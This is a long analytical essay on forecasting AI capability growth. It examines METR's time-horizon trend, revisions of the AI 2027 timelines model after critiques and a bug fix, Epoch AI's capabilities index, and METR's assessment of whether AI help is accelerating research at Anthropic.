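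Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that a good fit can't rule out a plateau. They also proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. Continued growth therefore doesn't refute their model, since a new technique may have taken over from the old ones. But the model can't forecast anything until someone specifies when the next technique will arrive and how much it will add.

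### Whether the 2024 kink was visible at the time

Moss calls the change of pace in METR's data a "well-known kink" and would have liked to try a line with a break around the time of OpenAI's o1. When METR published its trend in March 2025, the kink was easy to mistake for a recovery from a slower period.

On the original suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 minutes in February 2025. The doubling time was 18 months between the first two systems and 3.6 months between the last two. Over the whole two years it was seven months, the same as since 2019. It was therefore reasonable to see the faster growth as the frontier catching up with its earlier trend, and to forecast that the horizon would keep doubling every seven months.

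In August 2025, estimates of the doubling time still depended on the choice of starting point. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, which made 2024 only slightly faster than the historical trend. Five months later, METR's estimate for all systems since the start of 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks. The estimates cover different periods, but the gap shows how easily a few systems and a different choice of dates can change when the trend appears to speed up, or by how much. Growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't return to the old rate, which settled whether the trend had changed.

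Part of the kink may come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so steady progress in ability would have carried the time horizon through that range unusually fast. This could explain much of the jump after GPT-4o, since about 1.7 of the 2.6 doublings from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were below 30 minutes. It can't explain the slow growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which was in the same range, or the fast growth since early 2025, when the frontier was already above 30 minutes.

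The post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the broader objection that no known scale of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure. This is a serious problem for choosing between Moss's paths. It is less serious for the kink, because an oddity in METR's scale shouldn't make other measures speed up on the same date. According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became about twice as fast in early 2024. That index, like METR's scale, emphasizes things AI companies want to improve, but it combines many benchmarks and doesn't use human task times.

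### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

The usual explanation is that developers learned to train AI systems to reason at length before answering. They do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching a good result and works best where a program can check that result. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely known system of this kind.

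The best evidence for this explanation is that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but no similar change on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives systems no outside tools, and developers had not targeted it in the same way. Epoch AI warns that this contrast is weak, because WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

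The timing fits less well. If the index sped up in early 2024, it did so months before o1-preview came out. Greenblatt had also thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2.3 hours, and he saw faster progress than before but no very large jump. Reinforcement learning may have sustained the fast growth without starting it. Toby Ord has proposed another explanation, that systems improved mainly by using more computation on each task. Reasoning models do that too, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

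They agree on one prediction. *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth would return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of training compute and developers could no longer expand it as easily. METR's estimate of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown by November 2026, although the prediction extends through 2027. A new influence, AI's help with AI research, may also have masked a slowdown. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR judged that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, probably mostly because of this help.

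If training on checkable tasks explains the faster trend, AI systems should lag on tasks that are harder to check. The November update has some evidence of this. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Growth inside AI companies may also be slower. Naam found that OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The gap looks smaller at 50 percent success. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates for March, as the previous section did for October, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes, compared with 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, roughly midway between METR's first and latest estimates of the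 doubling time. The figure is rough, and it understates the growth if OpenAI's staff assigned harder work as the agents improved.

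## The AI 2027 timelines model and its revisions

Extrapolating METR's trend gives a forecast of AI time horizons. Forecasting when AI will take over a kind of work also requires assumptions about how long a horizon the work needs and whether horizon growth will speed up before AI reaches it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known attempt in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group has since publicly revised its model several times, moving its forecasts years later and then years earlier.

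### The April 2025 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and counts the doublings left before the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland's median for the required horizon was ten years of human work, or 20,000 hours, about 16 doublings away. Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half, about 10 doublings away. The doubling time had a median of 4.5 months and an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months. The method then adds about four months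 for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems than they have released. Finally, it shortens the remaining time to account for AI speeding up AI research.

A computer draws a value for each unknown from a distribution the forecasters chose, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 and the 80 percent range ran from October 2025 to 2039. His own median, which also allowed for factors outside the model, was 2030.

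This output is a prior predictive distribution in Box's terms, since Lifland and Jurkovic looked at METR's data when they chose their ranges but didn't use Bayes' rule to update the ranges on it. Box's original check therefore suits the model well, with METR's measured horizons as the data.

### How the horizon becomes infinite

Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to exponential growth, 45 percent to superexponential growth and 10 percent to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months.

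Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

T(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds T/(1 − d). With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, this limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of them. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

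H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where the exponent is ln 2/ln 0.9. The table compares this with exponential growth from the same start, leaving out any help from AI in research.

| Months after March 2025 | Exponential horizon | Superexponential horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 42 | 161 hours | 14 million hours |
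| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the two curves are still so close that ordinary scatter between AI systems would hide the difference. The shape of the curve also affects how much the forecasters' disagreement about the required horizon matters. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, and reaching it takes 28 months longer with exponential growth but less than eight months longer with superexponential growth.

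### A check against the past

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. Titotal ran the model backwards from 2025 (backcasting) and compared the result with the horizons METR had measured for earlier systems. The superexponential curve fitted them poorly. The model also implied that AI's multiplier on research speed had been below 1 a few years earlier, meaning that AI tools had slowed research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster.

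The forecasters' reply that December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, traced both problems largely to a bug. The model started with AI making software research 1.1 times as fast, and with Lifland's inputs this multiplier reached 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, which would make the multiplier 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, so it was 3.06 at that point. Since the model treats software as half of AI progress, overall progress at the halfway point was about 2.0 times its 2024 rate instead of 1.4.

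Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, but made the exponential curve fit the three earliest systems worse. In their reply, the forecasters admit that the good fit was partly luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing, which would have revealed the bug.

This is the clearest case in the model's history of a failed check leading to a correction. The check was informal because titotal compared curves on a plot and didn't calculate a p-value. All the data needed for it had been available in April.

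Most of titotal's other objections were about choices that the data couldn't settle. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three free constants, to METR's horizons, and both curves fit about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past data.

They disagreed about another objection, that the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The limit T/(1 − d) is 45 months whether AI systems start at 15 minutes or at a millisecond. The reply argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the systems already are. By that rule, a system with a one-millisecond horizon would be almost 20 doublings further back, so its first doubling would take three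 years and its horizon would become infinite after about 30 years. This is a fair answer, but the forecast then relies on knowing how the doubling time changes with the horizon, which is what METR's short series shows least clearly.

Titotal also objected that the simulations all started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, with no uncertainty. The forecasters thought a range would make little difference. But METR's 80 percent horizons can change by a factor of two depending on the choice of curve, and each factor of two moves the exponential forecast by 4.5 months.

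The second method, which Lifland trusted more, began with the date when AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added months for each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to past scores, with a ceiling they had chosen themselves, and it put the date in 2026. But the simulation instead used ranges that the forecasters set by judgement, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Showing that the S-curve was wrong would therefore not have changed the forecast. The forecasters largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and later dropped it.

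Another reviewer, Peter Johnson, had already prompted changes in May 2025 that moved Lifland's median by 18 months. The largest change, which accounted for 13 of those months, allowed for research getting harder as the easier improvements run out. It corrected the model's reasoning rather than a mismatch with data. Together with the bug fix, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

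The group's widely shared chart also made it harder to test the forecast on new systems in 2025, because it showed a simplified curve that the model hadn't produced, and a separate bug made that curve too high that year. The forecasters apologised for both. In their reply, they also roughly compared the forecast with later data. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of seven months counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, or about five counting from the forecast's publication on 1 April. (The forecasters gave four, but they counted one month too few between the two dates.) Both doubling times are longer than the median of 4.5 months but well inside the 80 percent range, so GPT-5 gave no reason to reject the model.

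### The replacement model and the parameter d

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that the group published at the end of 2025. The model first forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. It then tracks improvement in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can do all AI research. The third stage covers how fast AI improves itself after that.

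The new model measures progress in effective compute instead of months. Effective compute is the training compute a system would have needed with the methods of a fixed reference year, so more hardware and better software both increase it. The parameter d now describes how the difficulty of doubling the time horizon changes. Each doubling takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. At d = 1, the horizon grows exponentially as long as effective compute does.

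With median inputs, the old superexponential model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to a smaller boost from AI's help with research, a change that includes the effects of the bug and the diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds a year, and so does counting the computing power that experiments need. The last year comes from updated inputs, and 0.6 years of it reflects 80 percent horizons that had grown more slowly than expected. New data therefore explain only a small part of the shift, as the group acknowledges, and the rest came from rethinking how AI research works.

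The group's median for d is 0.92. Its main argument for a value below 1 is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that level with finite effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group also argues that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between them.

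The first argument fails if long tasks always carry some risk of an irreversible mistake. If every hour of work has the same small chance of ruining the task, halving that chance doubles the horizon, and the horizon becomes infinite only if the chance reaches zero. Steady progress in reliability would then produce ordinary exponential growth. The group considers a finite horizon less likely but doesn't rule it out.

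Past data only loosely constrain d, but the group rejected d = 0.7 partly because it fitted earlier systems badly. Lifland also estimated how hard doublings would be at different horizon lengths before seeing what his answers implied. Those answers suggested that the formula speeds up growth too much at short horizons, but he found no better formula that was as simple.

Small changes in d near 1 have large effects on the forecasts. If effective compute grows steadily, the time horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the current doubling time at d = 0.92, 20 times at 0.95 and 50 times at 0.98, and it never does at d = 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found that changing his model from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, the exponential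 version gave 2030. With the public version's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moved the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

It will take a while for data from new systems to distinguish d = 1 from d = 0.92. Suppose the current doubling time is 4.5 months and nothing else changes the pace. After 18 months, the horizon will have doubled 4.0 times if d is 1 and 4.6 times if d is 0.92. That gap of 0.6 doublings is about as large as the usual scatter of single systems around METR's original trend, and a slightly different doubling time could explain it. After three years, the gap is more than four doublings, and almost any check would detect it. By then, though, the horizon with d = 0.92 would be over 1,200 hours, longer than the six months of work that some forecasters might accept as enough for an automated coder.

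### Grading the 2025 predictions

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Across its quantitative measures, progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. Progress on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that the revenue of leading AI companies, previously at 80 percent of the prediction, had since exceeded it. The AI Futures Project attributed the low uplift score mostly to a mistaken starting point. Its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, made before METR published a study that found AI tools slowed programmers down.

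By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. It had also removed older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so some of the rise may come from this change in method.

The grading compares the scenario with later data, but it isn't a predictive check, because any outcome would produce a ratio of actual to predicted pace and the group set no value in advance that would have counted as failure. Using the ratio to correct the forecast also assumes that the scenario is wrong only about pace. The August update identifies a few events that a slower pace doesn't easily explain, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which the scenario placed in mid-2026.

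### Earlier dates in 2026

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons separately, so readers can distinguish data from judgement. METR had revised its task suite and measured three more systems, and recent growth had stayed fast, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one, not because a measurement required it but because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change shortens an exponential forecast by about six months.

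The August update added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The group had come to doubt that any particular time horizon, or even any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder. The uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the automated coder around May 2028. Starting instead from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, gives spring 2030.

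All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group says it may have subconsciously favored its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development much. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest influence on the new forecasts was METR's assessment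 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

Lifland and colleagues converted that assessment into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. That probability works like the p-value of a holdout predictive check, because the forecast came first and the model already tracked this quantity. The two-sided p-value is below 0.08. This check treats 1.7 as exact, although METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, AI's contribution would be at most 1.3, and the model would have failed less badly or not at all.

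The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. In these futures, the median arrival of the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because AI's effect grows more slowly in futures that meet both conditions than in most that match the 1.7-fold acceleration.

Filtering simulations like this is a way of applying Bayes' rule, so it can't show that the model is wrong. The surviving futures may match only because of an odd combination of inputs, which is a real concern because under 4 percent of the futures reached that acceleration. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these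 used the same METR assessment or Anthropic staff's reports about their own work, so they aren't independent of one another.

### Whether the model can fail a check

After the May 2025 changes, Lifland's 80 percent range for the arrival of a superhuman coder ran from April 2026 to 2052, which is so wide that almost no test could reject the headline forecast.

But the model has failed on intermediate quantities it predicts, first AI's past effect on research and then AI's effect on research in November 2026. A model with many inputs can still fail this way, because once the forecasters have chosen a distribution for every input, the predictions are fixed too, and the data can contradict them.

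The free choices matter more when someone tries to repair the model. Titotal counted nine parameters in the full superexponential version, while METR's trend then included only 11 frontier systems. With so little data, a forecaster can usually correct a miss by adjusting any of several inputs, and each adjustment leads to a different forecast. The group has also already used past horizons to reject low values of d, so a good fit to those horizons at d = 0.92 is weaker evidence than it would have been in April 2025.

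Data on time horizons cannot test estimates of the horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland's original 80 percent range for the horizon a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. Forecasting from uplift reduces this problem because the required uplift is less uncertain, but current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4x in an April 2026 survey, while METR measured 1.04x to 1.2x in a study and warned that these figures were probably too low.

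The August update also made explicit that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, an automated coder that arrives later than forecast won't count against the model unless someone can estimate how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

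## Capability growth when AI speeds up AI research

Most structural breaks come from something outside the quantity being forecast, such as a change in budgets or training methods. The AI Futures Project's November revision responded to evidence of a break caused by capability growth itself. Better AI systems may now be helping researchers build the next ones sooner, so gains in capability would speed up further gains. No outside event marks the start of such a break, and other causes of faster growth can produce much the same curve.

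### One scale for many benchmarks

A forecaster looking for such a break needs a measure of capability that covers several years. A single benchmark rarely does, because new AI systems soon score near the top of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

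The method is a form of item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. In the version that Epoch AI uses for a related index of mathematics tests, the chance of a correct answer is:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Suppose b is 150 and a is 0.2. A system with an ability of 150 succeeds half the time, and one at 155 succeeds 73 percent of the time. Raising ability from 165 to 170 adds only 3 percentage points, so an easy test can hardly distinguish two strong systems.

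Few systems have scores on every test, but systems with scores on both an old test and a new one make it possible to place both tests on the same scale. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, yet the estimated abilities rise in a roughly straight line over time. The straightness of that line depends on the formula, because a different assumption about difficulty would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others.

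### One line or two

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI scores sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The earlier rate relies partly on very uncertain scores from before 2023.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared a single straight line with seven alternatives, using a form of leave-future-out cross-validation. It scored them mainly on their typical error over the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

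With data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. In September 2024, the reasoning line starts nearly 5 points above the other one. This jump may explain why the estimated break came months before the first reasoning model. A single bent line can't include a jump, so its two parts have to meet earlier. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024.

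Epoch AI also publishes 90 percent prediction intervals around both lines, which provide most of what a predictive check needs. For mid-December 2024, the upper bound for non-reasoning systems is 139.2. OpenAI's o1, released that week, scored 142.7. Epoch AI did not present this comparison as a check, but it amounts to a rough holdout predictive check because the line for non-reasoning systems was fit without o1. The data are split by type of system rather than by date, and the non-reasoning line fails the check.

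AI's help with research probably did not cause the 2024 break. In a forum comment, Popst argued that the break came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to speed up researchers at AI companies. By that estimate, AI began speeding up their research around October 2025 at the earliest, which is also when METR's measured speed-up at Anthropic begins.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

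The evidence for a second break comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing.

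The data included scores for unreleased systems. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date each system from the day most employees could use it, but did not try the systems itself.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's documentation, AECI covers about 300 AI systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. In METR's main analysis, AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure is a ratio of fitted slopes and doesn't come from a predictive check.

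The interval covers only the uncertainty in each system's score. The estimated ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included systems from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

After considering the other evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic had roughly doubled its March 2024 to October 2025 pace of improvement, at least on clearly specified tasks. A factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thought other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR reached the 80 percent figure by judgement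 rather than calculation, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these figures. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

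An earlier case illustrates what redaction can hide. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The cause of faster progress matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the policy that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own research work is a plausible reason. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

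### The break in public scores

Epoch AI's published ECI scores allow a rough holdout predictive check of the same break. This calculation is new. A line fitted to the seven record-setting Claude systems from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released between February 2024 and September 2025, rises 13.2 points a year, and the systems scatter around it by about 1.2 points. With a flat prior and normal noise, the prediction for each later system is a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

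| AI system | Predicted ECI | Measured ECI | Gap | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 149.4 | 150.0 | +0.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 152.0 | 155.0 | +3.0 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 154.6 | 155.9 | +1.4 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 156.1 | 157.7 | +1.7 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 156.5 | 162.5 | +6.0 | 0.02 |
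| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 158.1 | 161.6 | +3.5 | 0.11 |

All six are above the old trend line, but only Fable 5 is far enough above it to count against the trend by itself. Singling out the largest of six misses also exaggerates the evidence. A new line through the five systems up to and including Fable 5 rises 1.4 times as fast as the old one. Without Fable 5, the ratio is 1.1.

These scores could therefore reflect a single jump instead of lasting faster growth. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the AECI data for released systems alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted system that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer unreleased systems make a single jump much less plausible, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Only Anthropic can produce the data on these unreleased systems,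 which provide the strongest support for a lasting change.

### Other reasons for faster growth

If capability had sped up only because Anthropic was expanding its training runs faster, growth in training compute would have sped up too. METR saw the internal figures and was confident that it had not.

Compute for research is harder to rule out. Researchers also need chips to test ideas on small systems before a large training run. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

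software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles research compute to match, progress doubles. Labour contributes 55 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applied to METR's 80 percent, AI's direct help would account for 44 percent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

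Whether to attribute the extra compute to AI depends on the question. Anthropic might not have bought it without AI's help, so an estimate of AI's total effect could reasonably include it. A forecaster who expects chips to become scarce should separate the effect of extra compute from AI's effect on researchers' productivity, because AI can keep raising productivity while a lack of hardware delays experiments. Only growth in research compute beyond its earlier trend can explain an acceleration, since the earlier pace of progress already reflected the earlier growth in compute.

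One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. If so, headcount should have grown faster than before, and the speed-up should fade once hiring returns to its old rate.

Reinforcement learning, the usual explanation for the 2024 speed-up, could also have raised the pace temporarily. If so, every developer that uses it should progress faster, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and growth should slow once developers can no longer expand its use quickly. METR's estimate applies to tasks of this kind, so it can't separate this explanation from AI's help with research.

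The choice of benchmarks might also create some of the acceleration. If Anthropic's internal tests emphasise what it was training its systems to do, AECI should accelerate more than outside measures. Public scores somewhat support this, with a ratio of 1.4 for Claude systems on Epoch AI's index, but they cover fewer systems and end in the summer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' systems. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look faster.

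Several of these could be true at once. In METR's account, which combines them, other factors are important at first and AI's help becomes the main factor by October 2026.

### Why feedback resembles a change of slope

Suppose P is the progress made since AI began to help with research, measured in years of progress at the old rate. Without any help, P rises by 1 each year. With feedback, each unit of progress adds an amount f to the speed:

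dP/dt = 1 + fP, so P(t) = (e^(ft) − 1)/f

If f is 0.7, progress is twice the old rate after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. In a rival model with no feedback, the rate doubles once, after six months, and then stays the same.

| Months since AI began to help | Progress with feedback | Progress with one change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
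| 18 | 2.65 | 2.50 |
| 24 | 4.36 | 3.50 |
| 36 | 10.2 | 5.5 |

In the first year, the two models never differ by more than 0.1 years of progress. At the earlier Claude rate of 13.2 points a year, that is 1.3 ECI points, about as far as a single system usually falls from the line. After two years, the gap would be obvious, at over 11 points. If feedback began in October 2025, METR's assessment covered almost exactly the period in which the two models look alike. Both models would score similarly when fitted to that year's data, but their forecasts for 2028 would be very different.

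A looser test for a break doesn't help with this. Epoch AI notes that its detection method assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous. If feedback from AI research made growth accelerate smoothly, a single-breakpoint method would still produce a date and two slopes, but the date would mean little.

The value of f may also change over time. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more work, and a fixed supply of chips limits how many ideas they can test. If these limits reduce f quickly enough, the speed rises for a time and then levels off at a higher value. The curve would look like it changed slope once, even though AI caused the whole change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details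 of that analysis.

The choice of scale can also mislead, since stretching the top of the index can make steady progress look like feedback and compressing it can hide feedback. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about difficulty shows how large this effect can be.

### Measuring the inputs

The explanations differ more clearly in what they require of the inputs to research. Cotra calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the company's overall rate of progress. Training compute and software efficiency multiply to give effective compute, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth and training compute kept growing at the same rate, software efficiency would have to grow three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If software had contributed two thirds, it would have to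 grow 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for the speed-up in software progress and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Speeding up labour alone then speeds up software progress only by the square root of the labour speed-up, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to about 10 because new ideas have become harder to find after months of faster progress.

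With Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.5-fold rise in software progress requires researchers to be 5.3 times as productive if research compute has stayed on its old trend. If research compute is twice what that trend implies, they need to be only 3.0 times as productive. Good figures for researcher productivity and research compute would therefore do much to settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli.

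Staff productivity is difficult to measure, partly because people mean different things by it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain means that the company would be equally happy if its staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post expresses doubt that Anthropic's systems had produced a gain that large.

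In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said their best internal system made them about 12 times as fast at their work. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that respondents to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Individual staff can also speed up much more than the company does, because researchers who set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for a training run.

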